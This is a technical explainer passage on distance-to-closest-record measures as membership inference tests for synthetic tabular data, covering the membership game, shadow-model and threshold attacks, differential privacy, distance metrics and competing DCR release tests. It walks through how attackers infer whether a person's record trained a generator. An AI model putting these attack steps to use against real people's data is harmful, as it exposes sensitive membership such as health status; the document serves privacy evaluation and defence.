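# Distance to the closest record as a test for membership in synthetic data, and what it misses

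## Synthetic data and the question of who was in the training set

Synthetic data are artificial records that imitate real ones. A hospital with a table of patients, one per row, can fit a statistical model to it and use the model to generate a new table. The new table has the same columns and much the same patterns, but no row describes an actual patient. The model is called the generator, and the real records it was fitted to are its training set. Organisations share synthetic tables when they cannot share the real ones, usually on the assumption that an invented row cannot harm anybody. That assumption is wrong if someone can use the invented rows to work out whose records were in the training set. A common check for this risk is to measure how far a record in one table is from the nearest record in the other, which is called its distance to closest record (DCR).

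The idea of synthetic records predates the machine learning that now produces most of them. In 1993 the statistician Donald Rubin proposed that data holders publish records generated by a model in place of confidential ones, as Turner, Stoel and de Wolf (2026) recount in *Synthetic Data Terminology in Official Statistics*. They use the term only for data from a model fitted to individual real records, which excludes placeholder data for software tests and data simulated from published averages. The distinction matters for privacy because a model built from averages can reveal no more than the averages do, while a model fitted to individual records can, in the extreme case, reproduce them.

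### Why organisations release synthetic records

Much useful data can't be published because it is confidential. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) gives this as its reason for looking at synthetic releases, since it holds records on individuals that would help research and policy. In health, the Simulacrum is a free synthetic version of England's cancer registry. Researchers can use it to learn the registry's layout and write their analysis code before they apply for the real data. Health Data Insight, the company that built it, says on its *Background* page that the artificial records "cannot be used to identify a real person". The best support for that claim is a design rule, described in the company's *Synthetic data generation method*, that every value comes from grouped counts covering at least 50 patients each. The generators in the list below have no such minimum built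 in.

Banks have the same problem with customer and payment records. *Generating and Using Synthetic Data for Models in Financial Services* (2025), by an expert group that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority convened, lists fraud detection, anti-money-laundering systems and fairness in credit as uses, and privacy vulnerability as one of the risks. Researchers often don't measure privacy. *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (Plasencia Palacios, Boudewijn and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 92 papers on synthetic data, in which 78 dealt with privacy uses and only 39 measured privacy in any way.

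### What a generator does

Generators typically work in two steps, which Houssiau, Cohen and colleagues (2022) set out in *TAPAS*, a toolbox for attacking synthetic data. Training adjusts the model's parameters to fit the real table. Sampling then draws new records, one after another, from the fitted model. Cormode, Maddock and colleagues (2025) survey the many designs in *Synthetic Tabular Data*, and four kinds recur in the privacy literature:

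- A Bayesian network stores which columns depend on which, and draws each value of a new record in light of the values it depends on.
- A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks trained against each other, one producing records and the other trying to tell them from real ones.
- A variational autoencoder compresses each record into a few numbers and expands them back into a record; new records come from expanding random numbers.
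- A diffusion model adds noise to real records step by step and learns to reverse the process, so that it can start from pure noise and arrive at a new record.

### The membership game

Researchers test whether a synthetic table gives people away by playing a game. Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2020), in *Synthetic Data*, describe a version that runs like this:

1. The attacker picks a target record, say that of a particular patient, and names it to the data holder.
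2. The data holder draws other people's records at random and flips a hidden coin. On heads, the target record joins them. On tails, some other random record takes its place.
3. The data holder trains a generator on the result and samples a synthetic table.
4. The attacker sees the synthetic table and guesses heads or tails.

In a membership inference attack, an attacker guesses whether a target's record was in the training set. Here, a coin flip decides whether the record is included. An attacker who ignores the released table is right half the time, while one who received the real table could look the target up and always be right. Stadler and colleagues score a synthetic release by how far it lowers the attacker's success rate from 100% towards 50%.

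In a version that needs less computation, the data holder trains one generator and the attacker guesses about many records, some members and some not. This measures how many people one particular release exposes, whereas repeating the coin flip with fresh generators measures how exposed one person is. Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) use both versions in *The DCR Delusion*. They train 1,000 generators per target for the older kinds of generator, and test 200 members and 200 non-members per generator for diffusion models, which take longer to train.

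In either version the attacker already has the target's record, but membership in the training set can itself be a secret. *Membership Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data through Overfitting Detection* (van Breugel, Sun and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an insurance company that obtains a local hospital's synthetic cancer dataset and wants to learn about an applicant. If the applicant's record helped to train the generator, the applicant probably has cancer. Membership would also be sensitive if the records came from clients of an addiction programme, but not if they came from a full national census, which is known to include everyone.

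Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) take the census point further in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*. They argue that unless a training set covers a whole population, the target can always deny being in it, because the person in it might be someone else with the same known details. They conclude that membership attacks are weak threats under realistic conditions. Their review covers attacks on models that classify or predict, not on generators. It also sets a standard of near-certainty, while an insurer deciding on a premium may accept much less.

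### What the attacker holds

An attacker's success depends on what the attacker has access to. At a minimum, this is the synthetic table alone. An attacker may also have reference data, which are real records from the same population and show what ordinary records look like. A better-equipped attacker knows the generator's design and can train similar generators. The strongest attacker has the trained model itself, including its parameters. Papers use names such as no-box, black-box, shadow-box and white-box for these levels, but Ward, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Synth-MIA* that the same name can mean different things in different papers.

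Researchers disagree about how much knowledge a data holder should assume an attacker has. *Finding Connections* (2026), on synthetic databases with several linked tables, assumes the attacker has only the synthetic data, because that is normally all a publisher releases. Van Breugel and colleagues would add reference data, since a publisher can't control what similar records an attacker may find elsewhere. Ward and colleagues also assume reference data, but not knowledge of the generator's design, because a publisher can defeat attacks that need the design by keeping it private. Houssiau and colleagues consider it good security practice to assume the attacker knows the design. Their position seems safer, because designs do become public, sometimes by the publisher's choice. Health Data Insight, for example, explains its own method on a public web page.

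### Scoring the guesses

Most attacks produce a score for each target, higher for likelier members, and the attacker turns scores into guesses by choosing a cut-off. Suppose an attacker has scored ten records, five members and five non-members (the numbers are invented):

| Score | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member? | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes | no |

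With a cut-off at 0.5, the attacker accuses six people, and four of them are members. Precision, the share of accusations that are right, is 4/6, or 0.67. Recall, the share of members found, is 4/5, or 0.80. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.67 \times 0.80}{0.67 + 0.80} \approx 0.73$$

That looks respectable until one works out the F1 score for accusing all ten people without looking at the data, which is 0.67.

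The AUC (area under the curve) does not require a cut-off. It is the chance that a random member scores above a random non-member. The member scores higher in 18 of the 25 such pairs in the table, so the AUC is 0.72, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

The true positive rate is the same as recall, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members whom the attacker wrongly labels as members. Here the attacker can identify two of the five members before making a mistake, which gives a true positive rate of 40% at a false positive rate of zero. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, argue for reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%, because an attack that is certain about a few people can look like guessing on average. Ten records are far too few for this, since one false positive among five non-members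 is already a rate of 20%, and measuring a rate of 0.1% takes at least a thousand non-members.

False accusations weigh more heavily outside the laboratory, where members are usually rare. If $p$ is the share of members among the people an attacker might ask about, then precision becomes

$$\frac{p \times \text{TPR}}{p \times \text{TPR} + (1-p) \times \text{FPR}}$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Jebreel and colleagues use this formula with $p$ at 10%. At the 0.5 cut-off, the invented attacker has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 40%, and precision drops from 67% to about 18%. Jebreel and colleagues ask for 95%. An attacker who finds 40% of the members would reach that only with a false positive rate below roughly 0.23%.

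### Shadow models and differential privacy

In a shadow-model attack, the attacker learns what a leak looks like from simulated examples instead of relying on intuition. The attacker needs reference data and the ability to train the same kind of generator as the data holder. In the procedure that Stadler and colleagues describe, the attacker draws many training sets from the reference data, trains a generator on each, and samples synthetic tables from it. The attacker then repeats these steps with the target record added to the training sets, so that half the synthetic tables are made with the target and half without. Whole tables are too unwieldy to compare directly, so the attacker reduces each one to a list of numbers. Yao and colleagues, for example, count how many synthetic records match the target on various random subsets of columns. The attacker trains an ordinary classifier on these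 numbers to tell the two groups apart, then runs it on the table that the data holder released. The attack takes a lot of computing time because Yao and colleagues train 1,000 shadow models and the attacker needs a new classifier for every target.

Differential privacy approaches the problem from the data holder's side. It is a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can change what a generator produces, and data holders usually enforce it by adding calibrated noise during training. Formally, take any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one record. A generator $G$ satisfies the definition if, for every set $S$ of possible outputs,

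$$P[G(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, P[G(D') \in S] + \delta$$

Small values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean that the output would have been about as likely without the person. This limit holds against every attack, including those not yet invented, and for any synthetic table sampled from the trained model. Houssiau and colleagues show that in the membership game, the true positive rate can never exceed $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the false positive rate, plus $\delta$. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1 and $\delta$ at zero, an attacker who accepts a 1% false positive rate can find at most about 1.1% of members.

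The guarantee weakens as $\varepsilon$ grows, however. In February 2024 Israel's Ministry of Health released records of the country's 2014 live births with $\varepsilon$ at 9.98, as Hod and Canetti (2024) report in *Differentially Private Release of Israel's National Registry of Live Births*. At that value the multiplier is above 21,000, so the formula by itself rules out almost nothing. Actual attacks may succeed much less often than the formula permits, since it describes the worst case. The guarantee also depends on the code. Stadler and colleagues attacked two generators that satisfied differential privacy on paper, with $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, and for some unusual records the attacks succeeded far more often than the limit allows. The software had read the range of each numerical column and the list of categories directly from the real data, which exposed people with extreme or rare values.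 Once Stadler and colleagues fixed this, the limit held for most of the records they tried.

### The intuition behind distance

Measuring distances requires neither differential privacy, which has to be built in before the generator is trained, nor shadow models, which take many training runs. Distance is used because a generator that memorises particular training records instead of learning the general pattern will produce synthetic records identical or very close to them. In a milder form, which van Breugel and colleagues call local overfitting, the generator produces more records around a training record than the population warrants. In both cases, the intuition, as Houssiau and colleagues describe it, is that a target record's presence in the training set is most likely to show in the synthetic data near that record. The simplest attack therefore classifies the target as a member if its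 nearest synthetic record lies within a fixed distance.

Houssiau and colleagues argue that even an exact copy of the target in the synthetic table is a problem only if the target's presence in the training set made that copy more likely to appear. A generator trained without the record of a 40-year-old with a common job and a common diagnosis may well produce that record anyway.

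## How the distance threshold attack works, step by step

Calling a target a member when its nearest synthetic record lies within a fixed distance is known as a threshold attack. To write it as a formula, let $x$ be the target, $S$ the synthetic table, and $\text{dist}$ some measure of the distance between two records. The target's distance to closest record is

$$d(x) = \min_{s \in S} \text{dist}(x, s)$$

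and the attacker calls $x$ a member if $d(x) \le t$, where $t$ is the cut-off. With $t$ at zero, the attacker is just looking the target up, and says "member" only if the synthetic table contains an exact copy. Houssiau and colleagues therefore describe the distance attack as a generalisation of direct lookup. An attacker who wants a score for each target, and not just a yes or no, can use $-d(x)$, which is higher for closer targets.

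The formula does not specify how to measure distance or where to put the cut-off, and the answer can depend on both.

### A worked example

Suppose a synthetic table has four columns, and an attacker wants to know about two people, A and B. All the records here are invented.

| Record | Age | Income | Sex | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target A (a non-member) | 40 | 50,000 | F | North |
| Nearest synthetic record to A | 43 | 60,000 | F | North |
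| Target B (a member) | 88 | 12,000 | M | Island |
| Nearest synthetic record to B | 70 | 20,000 | M | North |

The attacker first puts the numerical columns on the same scale. Otherwise, the difference of 10,000 in income between A and the synthetic record would far outweigh the difference of three years in age. A common method is to divide each difference by the column's range. If ages span 60 years and incomes span 100,000, A differs from the synthetic record by 3/60 = 0.05 in age and 10,000/100,000 = 0.10 in income.

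A single person with an income of ten million would stretch the range about a hundredfold, shrinking the income difference from 0.10 to about 0.001. The attacker can't take the range from the training set, which is secret. In their testing software, Ward and colleagues compute scales and encodings from the synthetic or reference data, because using the training set would give the simulated attacker an unrealistic advantage.

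Next, the attacker compares the categorical columns, most simply by counting a match as 0 and a mismatch as 1. Some distance measures work only on numbers, so for these the attacker uses one-hot encoding. This replaces a column such as sex with one column per category, with a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others.

Distances also depend on how finely the data divide people into categories. *Privacy-Preserving Tabular Synthetic Data Generation Using TabularARGN* (Sidorenko and Tiwald, 2025) describes a lending dataset in which one column, apparently for job titles, had almost 5,000 different values in 10,000 rows. Most pairs of people therefore count as a mismatch in that column, even if they do similar work. Sidorenko and Tiwald, who work for the synthetic data company MOSTLY AI, merged all values that appeared fewer than eight times into a single "rare" label. Distances generally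 fell, most likely because people with the "rare" label now matched each other.

The attacker then combines the columns into one distance. Gower distance, after the statistician John Gower, is a natural choice for tables that mix numbers and categories. It is the average difference over the $p$ columns:

$$\text{dist}(x, s) = \frac{1}{p} \sum_{j=1}^{p} \delta_j$$

Here $\delta_j$ is the scaled difference for a numerical column, and 0 or 1 for a category. For the two targets this gives

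$$d(A) = \frac{0.05 + 0.10 + 0 + 0}{4} = 0.0375$$

$$d(B) = \frac{0.30 + 0.08 + 0 + 1}{4} = 0.345$$

To find these nearest neighbours, the attacker compares each target with every row of the synthetic table. A thousand targets and a table of 100,000 rows require 100 million comparisons, which an ordinary computer can handle.

Finally, the attacker applies the cut-off. With $t$ at 0.05, A is within it and B is not, so the attacker calls A a member and B a non-member. Both answers are wrong, because A resembles many people and B resembles few. No other cut-off gets both right, because the non-member, A, is closer than the member, B, so any cut-off that includes B also includes A. Below 0.0375 the attacker calls neither person a member, and from 0.345 upwards the attacker calls both members.

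### Other distance measures

Hamming distance is the number of columns in which two records differ. It is the default in TAPAS, the attack toolbox by Houssiau and colleagues. It suits categorical data best, though TAPAS also allows it for continuous numbers, where any difference counts as a full mismatch. An income of 50,001 is then as far from 50,000 as an income of 100,000 is.

Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of squared differences. Squaring gives large differences more weight than small ones. Under one-hot encoding, a mismatched category changes two entries and adds 2 to the sum, while a number scaled to run from 0 to 1 can add at most 1. Unless the attacker corrects for this, categories count for more than they do in Gower distance.

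Cosine distance treats each encoded record as an arrow and equals one minus the cosine of the angle between two arrows. It ignores their lengths, so two different records have a distance of zero if their entries are in the same proportions. Sidorenko and Tiwald use it only to choose which records to attack. They compute each record's average cosine distance to its five nearest neighbours and pick the records with the largest averages.

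The four measures give the following results for the two pairs in the example. The Euclidean and cosine figures use one-hot encoding, and the cosine figures also assume that ages start at 30 and incomes at 10,000.

| Distance measure | A and synthetic record | B and synthetic record |
|---|---|---|
| Hamming | 2 | 3 |
| Euclidean | 0.11 | 1.45 |
| Gower | 0.0375 | 0.345 |
| Cosine | 0.0025 | 0.39 |

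The non-member is closer under every measure, so changing the measure doesn't help here. But a cut-off chosen for one measure doesn't work for another. At $t$ = 0.05, an attacker using Hamming distance would accept only exact copies.

The choice of measure can also change which record is nearest. Suppose the synthetic table also contained a 40-year-old woman in the North with an income of 90,000. Her record differs from A in one column and the 43-year-old's differs in two, so hers is nearer by Hamming distance. By Gower distance, her record is 0.10 away and the 43-year-old's is still the nearest. An attacker can also train a distance measure on data, and Houssiau and colleagues cite an attack on synthetic health records that does this.

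### Two directions

So far the distance has run from a real record to the nearest synthetic one. It is also possible to start from each synthetic record $s$ and find the nearest record in the training set $T$:

$$d'(s) = \min_{x \in T} \text{dist}(s, x)$$

Researchers call both measurements the distance to closest record, which causes confusion because they measure different things. Measuring from a target gives one number per person and shows whether the synthetic table has anything close to that person. To check whether the generator has been producing near copies, the distance is measured from each synthetic record to the training data, which gives one number per synthetic record. This requires the training set, so in practice the data holder does it, often as part of a pass-or-fail test before release.

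The two directions can give very different results. Suppose the only column is age, the training set has people aged 30 and 80, and the synthetic records are aged 31, 32 and 33. Measured from the synthetic records, the distances are 1, 2 and 3, which seem to suggest a privacy risk. Measured from the real people, they are 1 and 47, so the 80-year-old has nothing similar in the synthetic table. The average distance from the synthetic records can also hide a leak. If a generator copies one training record exactly and places thousands of other rows far from anyone, that average is large even though one person's exact record is in the table.

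In one paper, Sidorenko and Tiwald measure distance from synthetic records to training records to compare generators, and from target records to synthetic records to simulate attacks.

### Origins in attacks on image generators

The attack developed from research on image generators. Hilprecht, Härterich and Bernau (2019), in *Monte Carlo and Reconstruction Membership Inference Attacks against Generative Models*, proposed counting how many generated samples fall near the target. The attacker draws $n$ samples $g_1, \dots, g_n$ from the generator, picks a radius $r$, and computes the share of samples within it:

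$$\hat{f}(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\text{dist}(x, g_i) \le r]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the sample is within the radius and 0 if not. This is Monte Carlo estimation, which estimates a probability by drawing random samples and counting. Local overfitting should make the share of samples within the radius higher for members. The threshold attack is the special case where $r$ equals $t$ and the attacker calls the target a member if at least one sample is within the radius.

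Hilprecht and colleagues say the attack succeeds because it ignores distant samples, unlike the earlier Euclidean attack. They also tried a kernel density estimate, which uses all the samples but gives nearer ones more weight, and it did no better than guessing.

The attack was tested on generators trained on three standard datasets of small images. The attacker received equal numbers of members and non-members and labelled the half with the highest scores as members, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. For single records, the attack reached at most 60% accuracy against variational autoencoders and was less effective against GANs.

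The attacker was more accurate when judging a whole batch of records at once, so a signal too weak to identify one person's record can still reveal that a dataset was used for training. Hilprecht and colleagues had in mind a regulator who suspects a company of training on data it had no right to use. The regulator has two batches of records, one from the training set and one not, and guesses that the batch with more of the high scores is the training batch. Accuracy rose to between 72% and 100% for variational autoencoders and between 65% and 75% for GANs.

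Chen, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *GAN-Leaks*, replaced the count with the distance to the nearest sample, so that the attacker no longer needs a radius to compute a score. They call this setting "full black-box", meaning that the attacker can collect the generator's output but can't see inside it or choose its inputs. Their reasoning has three steps:

1. They assume that the more likely the generator is to produce a record, the more likely that record is to be a member.
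2. They estimate the likelihood of producing the record by averaging $e^{-\text{dist}(x, g_i)}$ over the samples.
3. This term shrinks quickly with distance, so they keep only the largest one, which belongs to the nearest sample. Adding more terms made almost no difference in practice.

Ranking targets by $e^{-d(x)}$ gives the same order as ranking them by $-d(x)$, which is the distance attack. The initial assumption is weak because a generator can also produce common records that were not in its training set. Chen and colleagues noticed that some records are easier than others for any generator to imitate, so they added a calibrated version of the attack that compares the distance with one from a second generator.

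For the uncalibrated attack, Chen and colleagues drew 20,000 samples from each generator and used squared Euclidean distance. They attacked GANs trained on photographs of celebrities, on intensive-care records with 1,071 yes-or-no entries per patient, and on the places where Instagram users in New York had checked in. They varied the size of the training set and measured the AUC:

| Data and type of GAN | 64 records | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | Largest set |
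|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, PGGAN | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.51 (20,000) |
| Faces, WGANGP | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.51 (20,000) |
| Patients, WGANGP | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.52 (8,192) |
| Patients, MEDGAN | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.51 (8,192) |
| Check-ins, WGANGP | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.50 (10,000) |

The attack was almost perfect against most of the generators trained on 64 records and little better than guessing against those trained on the largest sets. Chen and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since a GAN memorises a small training set but has to learn the general pattern in a large one. The type of GAN also mattered. At 512 patients, the AUC was 0.87 for one design and 0.54 for the other.

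Chen and colleagues report that their attack consistently beat the Monte Carlo attack, but they used the calibrated version for that comparison. Without calibration, their attack's AUC for faces was 0.51 to 0.53, depending on the GAN, while the Monte Carlo attack's was 0.50 to 0.52. The difference was never more than 0.01, so there is little evidence that the plain distance works better than the Monte Carlo count.

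An attacker who can choose the generator's inputs can search for the closest record it can produce, instead of relying on whatever samples it happens to produce. Against one of the face generators, this raised the uncalibrated AUC from 0.53 to 0.57, and access to the generator's parameters raised it to 0.59. An attacker who has only a published synthetic table can't search this way.

### Choosing the cut-off

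Chen and colleagues reported the AUC, which measures performance across all cut-offs. An attacker who wants a yes-or-no answer about a particular person has to choose one cut-off, and there are three main ways to do it.

The easiest way to set the threshold is to fix $t$ in advance. *Library of Attacks*, the guide to the TAPAS toolbox's methods, notes that this requires no access to the generator. But it is hard to know what a given value of $t$ means. In the four-column example, a Gower cut-off of 0.05 allows the scaled differences to total at most 0.2. That could be 12 years of age or 20,000 of income, but a single mismatched category adds 1 and rules out a match. In a table with 40 columns, the same cut-off allows a total of 2, so two records can differ in two categories and still count as close.

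The size of the synthetic table also matters, because adding rows can bring the nearest record closer but can never push it further away. If a data holder publishes 100,000 synthetic records instead of 1,000, an attacker with a fixed cut-off will accuse at least as many people and probably more, members and non-members alike, even though the generator is the same. One response is to try several cut-offs, as NVIDIA's *membership inference protection* metric does by repeating the simulated attack at multiple similarity thresholds. Repeating the attack shows how much the result depends on the cut-off, but not which cut-off is right.

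A second option is to derive $t$ from the distances themselves. The attacker measures $d(x)$ for many people and accuses, say, the closest 5%. This avoids the problems with units and table size, because only the order of the distances matters. However, the attacker always accuses 5% of the people, even if the generator has leaked nothing. Hilprecht and colleagues similarly labelled the top half of their targets as members, which made sense because they knew that half of the targets were members. Real attackers seldom know this share.

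The percentile is more informative if it comes from people known to be non-members. If an attacker sets $t$ so that 5% of these reference records are within distance $t$ of a synthetic record, the attacker can expect to accuse about 5% of other non-members from the same population. If many more than 5% of the targets are within that distance, some of them are probably members, but the attacker still can't tell which accusations are false.

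The third option is to learn $t$ by experiment, using a shadow-model attack in which the attacker reduces each synthetic table to one number, the distance from the target to the nearest record. TAPAS can then select the cut-off that gives the best accuracy, or a chosen true positive or false positive rate.

A learned cut-off can differ for each target. Suppose that B's nearest synthetic record is usually about 0.35 away when B is in the training set and about 0.50 away when B is not. A cut-off of 0.42 would then work well for B but badly for A. The method fails if the two sets of distances overlap so much that no cut-off separates them. It also loses the low computing requirements that make distance attractive.

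### The learned cut-off on behavioural health data

In *Aim High, Stay Private*, Ghasemizade, Dodds and colleagues (2025) used this version of the attack before releasing synthetic data from a study of student wellbeing. The study followed roughly 600 first-year students at the University of Vermont, who filled in weekly surveys and wore rings that tracked their sleep and heart rate. The generator, AIM, satisfies differential privacy.

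Ghasemizade and colleagues first showed that the original data were not anonymous. They had one table of ring measurements and another of survey answers, both without names. They linked four pairs of records across the two tables by matching the week, the perceived stress score and the approximate hours of sleep. These pairs gave them eight targets for the membership attack.

The simulated attacker knew the target's values and held a random half of the real data. The attacker ran AIM repeatedly, with and without the target, and each time measured the Hamming or Euclidean distance from the target to the nearest synthetic record. The attacker then chose the distance cut-off that best separated the two cases and applied it to a fresh synthetic table.

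The attack mostly failed. It did almost the same as guessing on three of the four ring records and marginally better on the other. On the survey records, it was close to guessing for three of the four and worse for the last. The tests used $\varepsilon$ = 10, a looser setting than the $\varepsilon$ = 5 that Ghasemizade and colleagues recommend for its balance of privacy and usefulness. They concluded that $\varepsilon$ = 10 protects against practical attacks on these data and that $\varepsilon$ = 5 is a fairly conservative choice.

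That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Eight records are very few, and Ghasemizade and colleagues chose them because they could be linked across tables, not because they were the most exposed to a membership attack. The students also answered surveys every week, so each target seems to be one week of a student's data. An attacker might learn more from all of a student's weeks together. Ghasemizade and colleagues also report only the closest-distance attack, but according to the guide to TAPAS, a different attack, which counts partial matches, is usually the most accurate in the toolbox. The mathematical guarantee doesn't make up for the missing evidence, because at $\varepsilon$ = 10 it rules out almost nothing, as with the Israeli birth records.

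Distance attacks can also do poorly without differential privacy. Sidorenko and Tiwald attacked two unusual records from a sample of 1,000 in the Adult dataset, a benchmark based on US census data. They trained 1,000 generators, half of them with the target, and turned off their software's protection for rare values. The AUC was between about 0.53 and 0.56 for direct lookup, Hamming distance and Euclidean distance. Sidorenko and Tiwald infer that their generator does not produce near copies of these records but leaks information in subtler ways. Other attacks in the same experiment detected this leakage somewhat better.

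## How the distance became a release test, and why it is popular

Before publishing a synthetic table, a data holder can measure how close the synthetic records are to the real ones, and withhold the table if they are too close. Some companies use this DCR release test, or a similar one, as their only privacy protection.

The measure is older than most of today's generators. *TabKDE* (2026), a paper on a new generator, cites work by Mateo-Sanz and colleagues from 2004. Older methods of protecting data altered real records or removed detail from them, so a published record still had a real original, and it was natural to measure the distance between them. Early synthetic data companies worked in a similar way. *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2026) says that the usual procedure between 2018 and 2022 was to train a generator, produce one table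 to replace the real one, and discard the generator. Since only that table would be released, it made sense to test it.

It is hard to decide what counts as too close. Some researchers report only the average distance, as Yao and colleagues note, which leaves readers to judge. Most tests instead use a holdout set of records that the generator was not trained on. The distances from these records to the training data show how close a new person from the same population comes by chance.

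### Five tests with the same name

At least five different calculations are called DCR. In the formulas below, $T$ is the training set, $H$ the holdout set and $S$ the synthetic table. The function $d(x, Y)$ gives the distance from a record $x$ to the nearest record in a table $Y$, and $P_5$ is the 5th percentile, the value that separates the closest 5% of records from the rest.

The calculation that Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, found among synthetic data companies measures everything to the training set. The table passes if

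$$P_5\{d(s, T) : s \in S\} \;\ge\; P_5\{d(h, T) : h \in H\}$$

The test requires the 5th percentile of distances to the training data to be at least as large for synthetic records as for holdout records. Some companies compare averages instead. The 5th percentile focuses on the closest records, where copying would show, but it doesn't measure how close they are. If the closest 4% of synthetic records became exact copies of training records, the 5th percentile would stay the same.

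Plasencia Palacios and colleagues turn the comparison into a score. They take a low percentile of the distances between real records, count the synthetic records that lie closer than that to a real one, and divide that count by the expected number. For 10,000 synthetic records tested at the 5th percentile, the expected number is 500, so 1,500 close records would give a score of 3. Unlike a pass-or-fail result, the score shows how badly a table fails.

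Another common test starts from each synthetic record and checks whether its nearest real record is in the training set or the holdout set:

$$\text{share} = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \mathbf{1}[d(s, T) < d(s, H)]$$

If the generator has learned only the general pattern, every real record is equally likely to be the nearest to a synthetic one. The expected share of nearest records that come from the training set is then $|T| / (|T| + |H|)$, or 50% when the training and holdout sets are the same size. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Creation begins with understanding*, subtract this expected share from the measured one and count anything below zero as zero. The expected share is 67% for their census data (32,561 training and 16,281 test records) and 90% for their credit-card data (27,000 and 3,000). A raw share of 75% would therefore be a warning sign in the census data but better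 than expected in the credit-card data.

Ties also affect the share. The formula counts a synthetic record as closer to the training set only if it is strictly closer, so a record equally far from both sets counts in the generator's favour. Ties are common in mostly categorical tables, where the distance can take only a few values.

*Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (Steier, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2025) states that a share of 50% or less means the table gives an attacker no information about whether a particular person was in the training set. That is too strong, because the share is an average. Suppose 100 of 10,000 synthetic records are exact copies of training records and the others are evenly split. The share is then 50.5%, within ordinary sampling error of 50%.

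It is also possible to start from the training records and compare their distances to the synthetic table with their distances to the holdout set:

$$P_5\{d(x, S) : x \in T\} \;\ge\; P_5\{d(x, H) : x \in T\}$$

This is easy to confuse with the company test. In their 2023 paper, Ganev and De Cristofaro write the pairs of tables as (train, synthetic) and (train, test), which could mean measuring from either table in each pair. Their 2026 paper makes clear that the measurement starts from the synthetic records. Steier and colleagues describe a version that needs no holdout set. The data holder compares each training record's distance to the synthetic table with its distance to the nearest other training record.

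Wang, Cardenas and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Generative Models on Tabular Transportation Data*, measure everything to the synthetic table and take a ratio:

$$r = \frac{P_\alpha\{d(x, S) : x \in T\}}{P_\alpha\{d(h, S) : h \in H\}}$$

Wang and colleagues developed the ratio for records of New York taxi trips, which can reveal where people live. A ratio below 1 means that training records have closer synthetic neighbours than holdout records do, which suggests overfitting. They use a percentile $\alpha$ instead of an average because usually only a small part of the training data is vulnerable.

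The ratio is the closest of these calculations to a membership attack. Suppose the 5th percentile is 0.04 for training records and 0.05 for holdout records, a ratio of 0.8. An attacker who sets the cut-off at 0.04 then finds 5% of the members while wrongly flagging fewer than 5% of the non-members. Steier and colleagues, who worked at the synthetic data company Gretel, simulate the threshold attack itself. They repeat it at several cut-offs, as NVIDIA's metric does, and turn the average result into a grade. They generally grade precision and accuracy below 0.5 as "Excellent", and 0.8 or above as "Poor". In their view, DCR tries to measure the same thing less directly.

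The last of the five does without a holdout set and compares the synthetic table with random data $R$, made by drawing each column's values evenly from its range:

$$\text{score} = \min\left(1, \frac{D(S, T)}{D(R, T)}\right)$$

Here $D$ is a typical distance to the nearest training record, such as the median. A score of 0 means the synthetic records are copies, and a score of 1 means they are as far from the training data as random records are. This test can't distinguish copying from accuracy, because any good synthetic table is closer to real data than random records are.

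A small invented example shows how much the choice of test matters. Suppose the only column is age. The training set has people aged 30, 40, 50 and 80, the holdout set has people aged 34, 43, 57 and 70, and the synthetic records are aged 31, 42, 52 and 60. There are too few records to use the 5th percentile, so the example uses the median instead.

| What the test compares | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
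| Synthetic to training, holdout to training | 2 years against 5.5 | Fail |
| Share of synthetic records closer to training than to holdout | 50% | Pass |
| Training to synthetic, training to holdout | 2 years against 5.5 | Fail |
| Training to synthetic, holdout to synthetic | 2 years against 3, a ratio of 0.67 | Fail |
| Synthetic to training, random to training | 2 years against 4.2, a score of 0.48 | Pass at a cut-off of 0.1 |

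Four records are too few to conclude anything about a generator, but the example shows that a table can pass one test called DCR and fail another test with the same name.

The tests also differ in how they respond to table size, since the nearest record tends to be closer in a larger table. When both sets of distances are measured to the same table, as in the company test and the ratio that Wang and colleagues use, its size affects both equally. The share compares distances to two different tables, so the training and holdout sets should be the same size or the expected share should be adjusted. When distances are measured from the training records to the synthetic and holdout tables, generating ten times as many synthetic records makes the synthetic table more likely to fail, even with the same generator.

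Papers even differ on whether a higher or lower score is better. A higher plain distance is safer, but a lower share is safer. Li and colleagues' adjusted share is best at 0. Achterberg, Haas and colleagues (2026), in *XGenBoost*, report $2(1 - \text{share})$, capped at 1, so their best score is 1 and a share of 75% becomes 0.5. The score in *Contrastive Learning-Based privacy metrics in Tabular Synthetic Datasets* (2025) is 0 when there is no apparent risk and can be negative. A reader therefore can't tell whether "DCR = 0.5" is good or bad without looking up the paper's definition.

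### Two companion measures

Data holders often use DCR together with two related measures. The nearest neighbour distance ratio (NNDR) divides a record's distance to its nearest training record by its distance to the second nearest:

$$\text{NNDR}(s) = \frac{d_1(s, T)}{d_2(s, T)}$$

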